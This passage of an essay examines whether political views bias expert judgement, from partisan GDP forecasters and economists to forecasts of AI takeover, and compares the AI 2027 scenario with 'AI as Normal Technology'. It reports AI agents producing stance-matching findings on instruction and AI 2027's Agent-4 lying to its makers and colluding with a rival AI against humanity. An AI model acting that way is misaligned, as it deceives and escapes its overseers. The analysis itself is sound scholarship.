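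In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) replied that there was no coding error and that nothing in the critique required them to change their conclusions. They had already run 883 versions of the analysis themselves and found an effect in 88% of them, though by a looser standard of significance. The dispute is about whether researchers choose analyses to suit their views, and the two sides disagree about which analyses are reasonable.

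The case for a political effect is weak, because it rests on nine anti-immigration teams and on how one sorts the disciplines. A reader of the blog post also questioned whether the result favours either side. Some libertarians support immigration because they hope it will weaken support for welfare, so they would welcome a negative estimate. The experiment is much better evidence that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data.

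*Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a repeat of the exercise with AI agents told to take a pro- or anti-immigration stance. In one set of runs, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reported a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. Agents running on two other models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, never reported a significant result that matched their assigned stance. Taking a political stance on instruction is different from sincerely holding it, so these runs mainly confirm that an analyst who wants a particular answer can often find it in this dataset.

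### Economic forecasters

Economists who predict growth find out within months how accurate they were. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, 2025) uses the Wall Street Journal's survey of professional forecasters, which publishes their names. The researchers looked up the forecasters' political donations, voter registrations and past partisan jobs. According to Lakdawala (2025), they could identify the politics of 122 out of more than 300 forecasters.

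*Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Kay, Ryngaert and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives the averages for 55 Democrats and 56 Republicans who, between 1986 and 2023, predicted growth in gross domestic product (GDP) two quarters ahead.

| | Democratic forecasters | Republican forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Growth forecast under Democratic presidents | 2.60% | 2.64% |
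| Growth forecast under Republican presidents | 2.68% | 3.11% |
| Average error under Democratic presidents | 1.42 points | 1.50 points |
| Average error under Republican presidents | 2.80 points | 3.16 points |

Republican and Democratic forecasters gave almost the same forecasts under Democratic presidents. Under Republican presidents, the Republicans became more optimistic by about half a percentage point, while the Democrats hardly changed. The gap remained when the researchers left out any one president and when they accounted for recessions.

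The evidence that this optimism made the forecasts worse is weaker. Republican forecasters made larger errors under Republican presidents, but in the simple comparison the difference could easily be due to chance. When Kay and colleagues adjusted for differences between forecasters and between months, the extra error was about 0.17 points and statistically significant. They conclude that partisan optimism reduces accuracy.

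There are some reasons to doubt this. Every American recession since 1986 began under a Republican president, so anyone who was optimistic under Republican presidents was likely to forecast less accurately, whatever the reason for their optimism. Republicans' average forecast was also slightly less accurate than Democrats' under Democratic presidents, when the two groups' forecasts barely differed. Some of the Republicans' extra error must therefore have had another cause.

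The researchers traced the gap to beliefs about tax. Republican forecasters became more optimistic when tax cuts were in the news, and Wake Forest University's *Are professional economists truly objective when forecasting GDP?* (2025) quotes Lakdawala as saying that they genuinely believe tax cuts do more for growth. If so, the gap comes from a shared belief about tax cuts rather than loyalty to a president.

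The researchers found no such gap in forecasts of inflation, unemployment or interest rates. Kay and colleagues explain this with a model in which forecasters combine a noisy signal, such as recent data, with a prior belief. In a standard version of such a model, the weight on the prior belief is N/(N + P). Here N is the variance of the noise in the signal, and P is the variance of the prior belief, which measures how unsure the forecaster was at first.

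Suppose a Republican and a Democrat start with forecasts one point apart and then see the same signal. If N equals P, the weight is a half and their forecasts end up 0.5 points apart. The gap is 0.9 points if N is nine times P and 0.1 points if N is a ninth of P. GDP is harder to predict than unemployment, so political beliefs have more influence on GDP forecasts.

Forecasts from the Biden years fit this explanation. Kay and colleagues note that when inflation rose, Republican forecasters predicted more of it than Democrats did. In the same slides, they suggest another possible explanation, that forecasters think politicians have more control over GDP than over the other variables.

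### Economists' published estimates

Academic economists rarely announce their politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, inferred them from the wording of academic papers. They identified 2,471 economists whose campaign donations or petition signatures revealed their politics, then trained a computer program to recognise the phrases each side tended to use. "Food stamps" and "welfare reform" were associated with the left, and "rent seeking" and "stock return" with the right. Because these phrases partly reflect what people study, the researchers also made predictions within topics. They tested the program on economists left out of its training, and then used it to estimate the politics of other authors.

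Economists' predicted politics were correlated with the estimates they published. The best-known example is estimates of how much top earners' taxable income responds to tax rates. If taxable income falls a lot when rates rise, high rates raise less money. The optimal top tax rate is 77% using the most left-wing author's estimate and 60% using the most right-wing author's. Minimum wage estimates also varied with their authors' politics, according to Columbia Business School.

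A modest difference in the underlying estimate can produce that change in the tax rate. One common formula for the best top rate is 1/(1 + 1.5e), where e is the percentage by which top incomes fall when the share that earners keep falls by 1%. A rate of 77% corresponds to an e of about 0.20, and a rate of 60% to about 0.44. Both values are plausible. The economic forecasters eventually learned what growth had been, but nobody knows the true value of e, so it is unclear which of these economists, if any, were biased by their politics.

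Economists' findings could also influence their politics. An economist who finds that taxes do great harm may start giving money to Republicans. To reduce this problem, Jelveh and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first half of each author's papers to predict the author's politics. They still don't claim to have shown that politics caused the differences. Methods taught at particular universities, for example, could affect both an economist's vocabulary and their results.

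The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond has argued that better data, more testing and peer review help to keep ideology out of economics. Peer review may help less than it should, because reviewers have political views too. Borjas and Breznau describe a 1975 experiment in which psychologists each assessed one of two manuscripts, which were identical except that one found student activists to be better adjusted than other students and the other found them to be worse adjusted. Left-leaning psychologists gave higher ratings to the version that favoured the activists.

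In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries judged statements about economics. They varied the name of the person who had supposedly made each statement. The economists judged the same statement differently depending on its source, which Javdani and Chang report as clear evidence of both ideological and authority bias.

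These experiments are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the correlations, because each person saw a randomly assigned version. Some of the difference may still be reasonable if the economists had good reason to trust certain authors less.

### Scientists who assess technological risk

Nuclear power and nanotechnology are closer to AI, because experts had to judge dangers that had mostly not yet occurred. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993) surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers for *Politics and Scientific Expertise*. Life scientists saw greater risks in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Scientists at universities or in state and local governments also saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants or for private laboratories or federal organisations.

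This could mislead anyone who studies the politics of AI experts. If university scientists are also more liberal than scientists in industry, some differences that come from the employer would look political in a survey that recorded only politics. It would also be hard to tell whether employers change people's minds or people who fear a technology avoid working for the companies that build it.

*Of Risks and Regulations* (Corley, Scheufele and Hu, 2009) came closer to measuring the influence of politics. It surveyed 363 leading American nanotechnology scientists and found that those who saw greater risks were more supportive of regulation, and those with conservative economic views were less supportive. But this political difference, like the one among American local officials over AI, was about policy rather than the size of the danger.

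Bao's survey of AI scientists is the closest comparison, though it found only a weak link between ideology and expected harm. We can't check the scientists' judgements in any of these surveys against a known level of risk, so we can't tell whether the liberals were too worried or the conservatives too relaxed.

### Whether politics makes forecasts less accurate

Over about two decades, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends. They gave probabilities for events such as a change of government or a war, and Tetlock compared these with what happened. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends.

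Being on the left or the right made almost no difference to the experts' accuracy. Their style of thinking mattered more. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones and are more willing to change their minds. The foxes were more accurate. The least accurate experts were hedgehogs with extreme views who made long-range forecasts about their own speciality. However, Tetlock didn't assign the experts their thinking styles, so some other trait might have made the foxes both more flexible and more accurate.

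Politics may still have affected experts' forecasts, despite Tetlock's finding about left and right. In his example from the early 1980s, conservative experts thought the Soviet system couldn't reform itself, while liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line would strengthen Soviet hardliners. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Afterwards, each explained them in a way that fitted what it had already believed.

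Politics can make both sides' forecasts worse without making either side less accurate than the other. For example, experts might forecast a series of events that each have an even chance of happening, with those on the left always saying 70% and those on the right always saying 30%. If we count an event as 1 when it happens and 0 when it doesn't, both groups have an average squared error of 0.29, while someone who always said 50% would have an error of 0.25. A researcher who compared left with right would find no difference in accuracy, although politics had pushed every forecast 20 percentage points away from the best one.

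The economic forecasters show that the opposite can also happen, because politics clearly moved their forecasts but hardly affected accuracy. Suppose that under Republican presidents, Republican forecasts were 0.44 points too high for political reasons and otherwise right on average. That would add 0.44², or about 0.19, to their average squared error. Since their average error was 3.16 points, their average squared error was at least 3.16², or about 10. Political optimism would then account for no more than 2% of it, and nearly all their error came from events that neither party's economists foresaw.

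For AI, this means that we couldn't tell how much politics had reduced experts' accuracy from a gap between liberals' and conservatives' estimates alone. Even if both groups were equally accurate, politics could still have distorted their judgement.

### How forecasts of AI catastrophe compare

Political beliefs are likely to influence expert judgement most where mistakes come to light slowly, people can argue about what happened, experts can choose their methods freely, and the public cares about the answer.

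| Judgement | Speed of feedback | Clarity of the outcome | Freedom in choosing methods | Public stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of immigration on support for welfare | None | Low: no agreed true value | High | High, but low for the participants |
| Economic growth | Months | High, apart from revisions to the data | Moderate | High |
| Effects of taxes and minimum wages | Years, if ever | Low | High, within limits set by reviewers | High |
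| Dangers of nuclear waste or nanotechnology | Years to decades | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Tetlock's political events | Months to years | High, because he wrote questions he could score | High | High |
| AI catastrophe | Almost none before the event | Low | Very high | Very high |

The clearest difference between AI risk and these other fields is feedback. Someone who spreads a 10% chance of catastrophe evenly over 50 years gives any one year a 99.8% chance of passing safely, while someone who sees no risk gives it 100%. A safe year is therefore almost no evidence about which of them is right. Forecasters can learn from smaller incidents, but they disagree about what those incidents imply for an AI takeover.

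Ordinary people's expectations suggest that feedback reduces political bias. *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses* draws on surveys of American households over 12 presidential elections. When the presidency changed hands, Republicans' and Democrats' expectations about the national economy reversed sharply, but their expectations about their own finances did not. This may be because people see their own bank balance every month, but they may also have less reason to think that a president affects it. Feedback doesn't eliminate the bias, however, since professional forecasters saw new growth figures every quarter for decades and still differed by party.

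The outcome is also harder to judge for AI than for growth. Everyone can read the same GDP figure, while surveys of AI experts have asked about "major harm" without defining it. A sudden takeover would be obvious, but people might argue for years over whether a gradual loss of control had happened.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe have even more freedom than the immigration researchers, who at least shared a dataset. They can choose which past events to compare AI with, as Hanson did with earlier technologies, or reject such comparisons, as Yudkowsky largely did. No standard method requires them to justify that choice. The public stakes have also risen since American politicians took opposing positions on superintelligence in September 2026.

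On all four features, forecasts of AI catastrophe are more exposed to political influence than forecasts of growth. In the forecasters' model, a signal this noisy leaves experts relying mostly on their prior beliefs, which helps explain why AI experts' estimates range so widely. Those prior beliefs aren't necessarily political. Republican and Democratic economists already disagreed about tax cuts, which bear directly on growth. So far, the parties have not divided in that way over the questions that matter most for AI takeover, such as whether advanced systems will have goals of their own or how quickly they will improve.

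The comparison is also too rough to predict the size of any effect. Six kinds of judgement are too few to show which of the four features matters most, especially since slow feedback and unclear outcomes usually occur together. We cannot convert a half-point shift in a growth forecast into a shift in the probability of extinction either.

Researchers could test the comparison on AI itself, because experts also make forecasts that can be checked within a year or so, such as how well new systems will score on a particular test. If the forecasters' model is right, experts' politics should predict their long-range forecasts better than these short-range ones. If politics predicted neither, the wide disagreement about catastrophe would have to come from beliefs that have little to do with left and right.

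## Does a political correlation show that a judgement is unreliable?

Suppose a future survey finds that AI experts' politics strongly predicts how likely they think an AI takeover is. Many people would conclude that the experts are only expressing their politics and that we can ignore their estimates. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Experts' politics predicts their estimates of the chance of AI takeover.
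2. Politics has no bearing on whether an AI takeover will happen.
3. If something that has no bearing on the truth predicts a judgement, the judgement does not track the truth.
4. Therefore, experts' estimates of the chance of AI takeover do not track the truth.

Here, expert judgement tracks the truth if experts are more likely to call a risk high when it is high than when it isn't. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise.

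There is little evidence yet for the first premise. Bao found only a weak correlation between AI scientists' ideology and the social harms they expected, and even a strong one would not show that politics had influenced them. But the other premises matter more, because a better survey could still support the first.

### Causes and reasons

An expert's vote can't make an AI system more or less obedient, so in that sense politics has no bearing on AI takeover. But the experiences that led the expert to vote that way may be evidence about AI.

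A cause of a belief can also be a reason for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that his friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, which is usually a boy's name. The memory helps cause the belief and also justifies it. If a hypnotist had planted the same belief, the hypnosis would explain why White held it but would give nobody a reason to agree.

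Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, defines an irrelevant influence as something that influenced a person's belief but does not bear on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. In her example, being born in San Francisco may have influenced Elise's views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are true. It does bear on a belief about where Elise was born.

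A forecast of AI takeover combines several beliefs, and political experience is relevant to only some of them. A former regulator, for example, may have spent twenty years watching firms ignore safety warnings when a rival was about to launch a product. That experience may have moved her to the left, and it is also evidence about what AI companies will do in a race. A former diplomat who saw rival governments keep to arms treaties has evidence about how states might behave. Neither career provides evidence about whether a particular training method will produce an obedient system.

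Suppose a takeover requires a company to release a system too early and the system to turn out disobedient. The regulator puts the chance of an early release at 80%, while a colleague who trusts companies more puts it at 40%. Both put the chance that such a system would be disobedient at 10%. Their forecasts are therefore 8% and 4%, and each can defend the difference by describing what they have seen companies do. If they agreed about the companies but disagreed along party lines about how likely the training method was to produce a disobedient system, the same gap would be much harder to defend.

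Even relevant experience can be one-sided. A regulator, for example, probably meets more firms that cut corners than firms that don't. People also choose what to read and whom to talk to. An essay in Phenomenal World argues that the choices about information that drive political polarisation aren't irrational. It compares the problem to overfishing, where individually sensible choices add up to a bad result. If that is right, experts could reason well from what they have seen and still differ by party. Some of them would still be wrong, because good reasoning from a skewed sample can produce a bad estimate.

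### How much a biased report is worth

The weakest step is the claim that a judgement can't track the truth if something irrelevant predicts it. An invented example shows why. Two groups of experts with different politics assess many new technologies and report whether each one is high risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Says "high risk" when the risk is high | 80% | 50% |
| Says "high risk" when it is not | 60% | 20% |

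Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 technologies are high risk. An expert from group A would call 80 of those 100 high risk, along with 540 of the other 900. Only 80 of those 620 warnings would be correct, so a warning from group A raises the probability that a technology is high risk from 10% to about 13%. An expert from group B would give 50 correct warnings and 180 false ones, so a warning from group B raises the probability from 10% to about 22%.

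Politics predicts these reports quite well. Group A calls 62% of technologies high risk and group B calls 23% high risk. If the groups are the same size, that is a correlation of about 0.39, which accounts for about 16% of the variance. No party gap in the polls of the public accounted for much more than 7%. Yet experts in both groups say "high risk" more often when the risk really is high, so their reports are still evidence about the risk. The economic forecasters were a real example, because their politics predicted their growth forecasts but reduced their accuracy only slightly.

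The tilt makes group A's warnings less valuable. Group B is also slightly better at distinguishing the two kinds of technology, since its two percentages differ by 30 points and group A's by 20, but this explains only part of the difference in the value of their warnings. If group A raised false alarms in only 50% of cases, the groups would be equally good by that measure, and a warning from group A would still raise the probability only to about 15%.

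A report that goes against a group's tilt counts for more than one that goes with it.

| Report | Probability after hearing it from group A | Probability after hearing it from group B |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" | 12.9% | 21.7% |
| "Not high risk" | 5.3% | 6.5% |

A warning from group A multiplies the odds that a technology is dangerous by about 1.3 (80% divided by 60%), while reassurance from the same group halves them (20% divided by 40%). Group B's warning multiplies the odds by 2.5, and its reassurance divides them by only 1.6. We should therefore pay particular attention when an expert from an alarmed group says that a technology is safe, or when one from a relaxed group says that it is dangerous.

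If one expert from each group warns about the same technology, and their errors are independent, the probability rises to about 27%. If group A's expert warns and group B's does not, it falls slightly, to 8.5%, so we learn almost nothing when they disagree along the expected lines. Experts who have read the same reports are likely to make the same mistakes, though, so their agreement would raise the probability by less.

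Group A's warnings would be worthless only if its experts said "high risk" equally often whatever the real risk was. To find out if they do, we would have to compare their reports with the facts, not just with the other group's reports. This is a serious problem for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases from which to work out the percentages. If we know that a group leans towards alarm, we have a reason to give its warnings less weight, but we can't work out how much less from that alone.

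### Political beliefs that come as a package

A stronger argument for doubt considers many beliefs at once. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, lists nine claims about American politics, on subjects including abortion, guns, immigration, carbon taxes and the minimum wage. He calls them *orthogonal*, meaning that a position on one does not commit a person to a position on another. Americans' answers still tend to be correlated. He cites a survey of 406 people in which the correlations between political identification and the answers ranged from 0.48 to 0.58 in absolute value.

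If conservatives were right about all nine, liberals would have to be wrong about all nine. Joshi calls this being *anti-reliable*, which is worse than being unreliable. He contrasts this with a difficult physics exam that has two answers to choose from for every question. Physicists would mostly choose the right ones, while everyone else would guess and get about half right. The physicists would therefore cluster around the correct answers, and everyone else would be scattered.

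Political opinions fall into two clusters, and Joshi finds it hard to imagine how millions of people could be drawn to the wrong answer on many unrelated subjects. He thinks it more likely that neither side is right about everything and that people on both sides hold their views partly for reasons unrelated to whether those views are true. Anyone who confidently accepts all of one side's views should therefore become less confident, or look for the evidence that people on the other side have seen.

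One reply is that the questions may share a premise. Joshi imagines an engineer planning a moon landing who uses 2.62 metres per second squared for the moon's gravity instead of 1.62. Many of her calculations will be wrong, all because of that one mistake. Similarly, someone who wrongly believed that the state should provide little beyond police and courts would give wrong answers about health care, unemployment insurance and housing.

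He accepts such cases but doubts that any one principle connects his nine claims. For example, two people who both want to help the poorest can still disagree about the minimum wage, because economists disagree about whether it puts poor people out of work. If five principles connected the nine claims, a partisan would still have to explain why the other side was wrong about all five.

Joshi says his challenge does not apply to people, such as libertarians and Marxists, whose political views might plausibly follow from a core principle. This exception matters for AI because distrust of concentrated power can lead American libertarians both to oppose AI licensing and to fear a singleton. The principle could still be wrong, but holding these two opinions together is not suspicious.

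Another reply is that one side may be more reliable. Joshi considers several possible reasons. He argues that lower intelligence would at best explain guessing, not consistent error, and that neither side distrusts experts on every subject. Some psychologists have linked conservatism to paying more attention to threats, but whether that improves anyone's judgement depends on how dangerous the world is, and people disagree about how dangerous AI is.

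He thinks the most promising explanation is that liberals and conservatives have different moral intuitions. Conservatives will make systematic mistakes if respect for loyalty, authority and sanctity leads people astray, and liberals will if it helps people to see moral truths. This explanation is less useful for forecasts, because the likelihood of an AI takeover is not a moral question.

In *The Rational Partisan*, Hedden argues that one cluster of opinions can be right without the people in the other being drawn towards falsehood. In his model, everyone who thinks independently is more likely than not to answer each question correctly. If the chance is 60% and there are ten questions, only about 0.6% of these people will get them all right. That is more than will give any other particular set of answers, so a cluster forms around the truth. Other clusters form when some people copy all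 the opinions of a leader who happened to make a few mistakes.

On this model, people who learn that they are at the centre of one of two clusters should raise their estimate of the chance that they are right about everything from 0.6% to around 50%. But Hedden notes that their confidence on any question that divides the clusters should fall to around 50%, unless they have evidence about the question itself or about which cluster is the independent one. His model therefore gives them little reason to be confident about a single disputed forecast, and on this point his advice is close to Joshi's.

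So far, views on AI catastrophe are not part of either package. In Politico's poll, their link with the 2024 vote was far weaker than the correlations for the nine claims. Joshi says the pressure to moderate grows as views cluster more strongly, so his argument now gives AI experts little reason to doubt their forecasts. They would have more reason if views on takeover became as predictable as views on guns. An expert who changed their mind just after their party did would then have more reason for doubt than one who had held the same view for years.

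### When an irrelevant influence should worry someone

A single belief can also look suspicious because of its origin. Vavova discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on facts. Those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably did so because of where he had studied.

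We can't give up every belief that has an irrelevant cause, because we would have almost none left. Vavova proposes that people revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason is one that doesn't rely on the belief or on the arguments for it.

She illustrates this with an imaginary experiment. Participants watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pet therapy helps chronically ill patients. The experimenters then reveal that half the videos contained hidden cues that made people read the data in a particular way. A participant can't reply that the data were convincing and so they must have seen a video without the cues, because someone who had seen the cues would say the same. There is a 50% chance that the cues affected their judgement, so they should be less confident. Someone could also have secretly influenced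 the experimenters, but the participant has no evidence of this and needn't worry about it.

According to Vavova, White thinks that irrelevant influences are worrying only because they point to disagreement. On his view, Cohen's problem is that intelligent people at Harvard disagree with him, or would if they existed. She replies that if a dictator brainwashed a whole population, the lack of disagreement would not make their beliefs any safer. Her reply seems right, since disagreement is not the only sign that something has gone wrong.

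White also worries that if people had to prove their own reliability on independent grounds, they would end up doubting everything. Vavova's rule avoids this because it applies only when people have a positive reason to suspect a mistake, not whenever they lack such proof.

Suppose an AI expert learns that colleagues who have seen the same evidence give different estimates of takeover depending on their party. Under Vavova's rule, she must set aside her own arguments about takeover and ask if her party is better placed than the other to judge AI. If she has no reason to think so, she should become less confident, because she is in the same position as Cohen, who had always considered the two universities equally good. She could reasonably keep her confidence if she knew, for instance, that most of her opponents had copied their estimates from a politician.

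She would still not know whether to raise or lower her estimate. She would learn from the survey that it is higher than her political opponents' estimates, but not whether it is too high. Vavova accepts that people can't generally correct for an influence without knowing how it has affected them.

Someone can also have a reason to investigate without having a reason to change their mind. Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023) describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant factor causes worry about a belief but does not justify giving it up. A correlation as weak as the one in Bao's survey is probably a gray case. The sensible response for an AI expert would be to recheck the steps in the forecast that politics is most likely to have affected.

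### Political opponents as judges

How much a disagreement should trouble you depends on how reliable you think the other person is. Joshi describes an account by the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) of when another person counts as an equally good judge. On this account, you set aside your own reasoning about the disputed question and ask whether the other person is as likely as you to get it right.

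Imagine that Abby and Claire disagree about abortion. When Abby sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still believes that Claire is wrong about immigration, policing and the minimum wage. Abby therefore doesn't consider Claire an equally reliable judge, and may see little need to change her mind. Claire can reason the same way about Abby.

This defence is weak if the worry is political bias. If politics has distorted Abby's opinion on abortion, it may have distorted her opinions on immigration and policing too. She can hardly use them as independent evidence that Claire is a poor judge.

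AI experts can't easily use the defence in any case, because many of those who disagree with each other about extinction risk are progressives and can't dismiss one another over their politics. The weak link between politics and AI forecasts makes political bias a less plausible explanation for the experts' disagreement, which makes the disagreement harder to dismiss.

AI experts who disagree with a political opponent should ask whether being wrong about politics makes a person wrong about AI. Someone who misjudges how companies respond to competition may well misjudge an AI race, but could still be an excellent judge of training methods.

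People can also have good reason to treat each other as reliable when neither is. Joshi (2025), in *Zetetic Intransigence and Democratic Participation*, imagines two medieval doctors trying to cure a plague patient. Both do worse than chance, but the evidence each has justifies believing that both do better. If they disagree, each should become somewhat less confident. AI experts may be in a similar position with their long-range forecasts. They could reasonably moderate their views when they disagree, but if both estimates are bad, a compromise between them may be bad too.

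### Low estimates and shared errors

The political bias argument that people often use to discredit warnings about AI applies equally to confident reassurance. If politics predicts experts' estimates, it predicts the low ones as well as the high ones. Someone who dislikes regulation and puts the chance of takeover at 0.1% has as much reason to check their reasoning as someone who dislikes large companies and puts it at 50%. In the invented example, group B's reassurance lowered a 10% probability only to 6.5%, because its experts were inclined to be reassuring anyway.

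Ignoring the experts would not imply that the risk is low. If their reports were worthless, readers should keep their starting estimates, whether 10% or 1%. Politics may have influenced those estimates too, and readers would have no expert opinion to correct them.

Averaging the two sides' estimates doesn't solve the problem either. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 50% is about 25%, but averaging the log-odds gives about 3%. Both results also depend on how extreme each side's estimate is.

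If a survey found no correlation between politics and experts' estimates, this would not show that the estimates were reliable. If both groups in the example called 70% of technologies high risk, regardless of the actual risk, politics would not predict their estimates. But a warning from either group would also provide no information, so a technology with a 10% probability of being high risk would still have a 10% probability after the warning.

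Experts with different politics can easily share an error, as the economic forecasters did. AI experts learn from many of the same papers and rely on many of the same tests. If they all wrongly assumed that a system which behaves well in tests will behave well in use, liberals and conservatives alike would underestimate the risk. Both groups might exaggerate it if they all overestimated how quickly laboratory results lead to working products.

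## How do political assumptions enter AI scenarios?

A scenario contains dozens of judgements, many of them about presidents, companies and treaties rather than machines. Any of these judgements could reflect the writer's politics, and a reader caught up in the story may not notice. A survey that asks experts for a probability, by contrast, gives researchers one number per expert to compare with that expert's politics.

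Anyone who writes an AI scenario has to choose the main actors and decide what governments do by default, whether rivals can make and keep agreements, and whether firms or states lead. The writer also chooses where events could take another course and which ending to present as good. Scenarios mix these choices with technical assumptions, such as how fast AI improves and whether training can make it obedient.

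### Two ways of describing the future

*AI 2027* has two endings. Its team wrote the first by starting from the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next. They discarded the story and started again many times until they had a version they found plausible, which ended in human extinction. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They then wrote a second branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so only the first ending came from asking what was likely.

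In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a worldview rather than a story with a plot and characters. They describe what they consider the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they chose "normal" to signal an alternative to the superintelligence worldview, which they think dominates the debate.

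The table sorts the main differences between the two accounts by whether they concern technology or institutions.

| Choice | *AI 2027* | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Large economic effects take decades | Both |
| Control of AI | Training leaves AI with goals of its own | Audits, monitoring and fail-safes keep AI in check | Mainly technical |
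| Main actors | One company, the White House and China | Many firms, their regulators and their workers | Institutional |
| Government default | Stay ahead of the rival state | Regulate each industry separately | Institutional |
| Who leads | A private company in the US, the state in China | Private firms | Institutional |
| Better outcome | Humanity survives, with power in few hands | People stay in control, but inequality remains | Value judgement |

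### Reasons behind the institutional choices

Very few people make the important decisions in *AI 2027*. The leading company, OpenBrain, limits knowledge of its best system to about 200 of its researchers and 50 government officials, though there are Chinese spies among them. According to a footnote, Congress and the courts don't intervene because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. America's allies know even less. The scenario therefore depends on a political theory of how the United States would behave in an emergency, and someone with more faith in Congress would write a different scenario about the same AI systems.

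Narayanan and Kapoor expect governments to handle AI much as they handled earlier dangerous industries. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by cutting corners on safety, because the harm fell on other people. Regulation made the companies pay for that harm, and they stopped competing this way. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo had a strong safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

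These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the two chose industries in which regulation eventually worked. Many of the safety rules came only after people had died, and a government could not wait until after an AI takeover to write better rules. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is an exception. They also leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That is reasonable for one essay, but it excludes the part of government that matters most in *AI 2027*.

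The accounts differ again over agreements between states. In *AI 2027*, China approaches American diplomats about arms control without success. It later offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses because OpenBrain's leaders tell him that America is winning. Yet the American and Chinese AI systems reach a bargain at humanity's expense and build a new system to carry it out. The *AI 2027* team gives a technical reason for this contrast, that superintelligence could make it easier for rivals to coordinate, but the president's refusal rests on a judgement about politics.

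In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Kapoor and Narayanan give a different reason to doubt that governments could stop advanced AI from spreading. Nuclear controls are at least somewhat enforceable because it is hard to build a weapon without enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, whose basic techniques are well known. Officials in *AI 2027* note that large data centres are hard to miss, so it might be possible to check compliance with a treaty. Whether data centres could serve as the bottleneck is partly an engineering question, so people who agree about diplomacy can still disagree about it.

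A report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) takes the more hopeful view of treaties, recommending a deal between all the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. That proposal makes sense only if governments can observe what their rivals are doing and would rather keep the deal than cheat.

### The fork and the endings

*AI 2027* splits into two branches when a committee of company leaders and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a system that may be working against its makers. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one branch and 6–4 to slow down in the other. The AI and the evidence against it are the same in both, so whether humanity survives may depend on two members changing their votes.

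The scenario branches on a committee's decision, but the better ending also depends on technical luck. The company's researchers isolate copies of Agent-4, catch them telling contradictory lies and build a successor whose reasoning people can read. A reader who doubts this would work should expect the slower branch to end badly too, however sensible the committee is.

Neither account has an ending that everyone would call good. The *AI 2027* team says the slowdown ending is not a recommendation. In a footnote, they liken the committee that ends up in charge to the "conditioners" imagined by C. S. Lewis, who shape all later generations as they please. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have downsides, such as inequality, that resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. A socialist and a libertarian could accept both descriptions as forecasts and still disagree about which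 future would be worse.

### When a few months decide everything

The two accounts agree that the lead in AI is short. In *AI 2027*, China's leading company is two months behind OpenBrain when the committee meets, and Kapoor and Narayanan think that adversaries can match the most advanced systems within months. *AI 2027* presents the short lead as a reason to race, while Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a lead this short isn't worth sweeping government powers to protect.

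Most of this disagreement comes from different views on speed. Agent-4 makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week, so a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress, and officials might well fear giving it up. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take decades to adapt, so two months in the laboratory matters much less. A reader might mistake this largely technical disagreement for a political one between national security hawks and civil libertarians.

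Some of Kapoor and Narayanan's caution about government intervention is political. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on expected rather than demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government process. They want a stronger justification for such measures. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software, which would have weakened the technology that now protects online banking. The government later abandoned those attempts. Someone who cares a great deal about liberty would share this caution even if AI were advancing quickly.

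Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm. For instance, hospitals and power grids would get better defences against hacking, and companies that make synthetic DNA would screen their orders more carefully. But this requires many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government is bad at that. Their case is convincing as advice to governments, but less so as a prediction that governments will follow it.

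### What scholars find in the texts

Several scholars have classified accounts like these by interpreting the texts. None of them measured the writers' party or ideology, so their work shows which political ideas appear in a text but not whether those ideas came from the writer's own politics.

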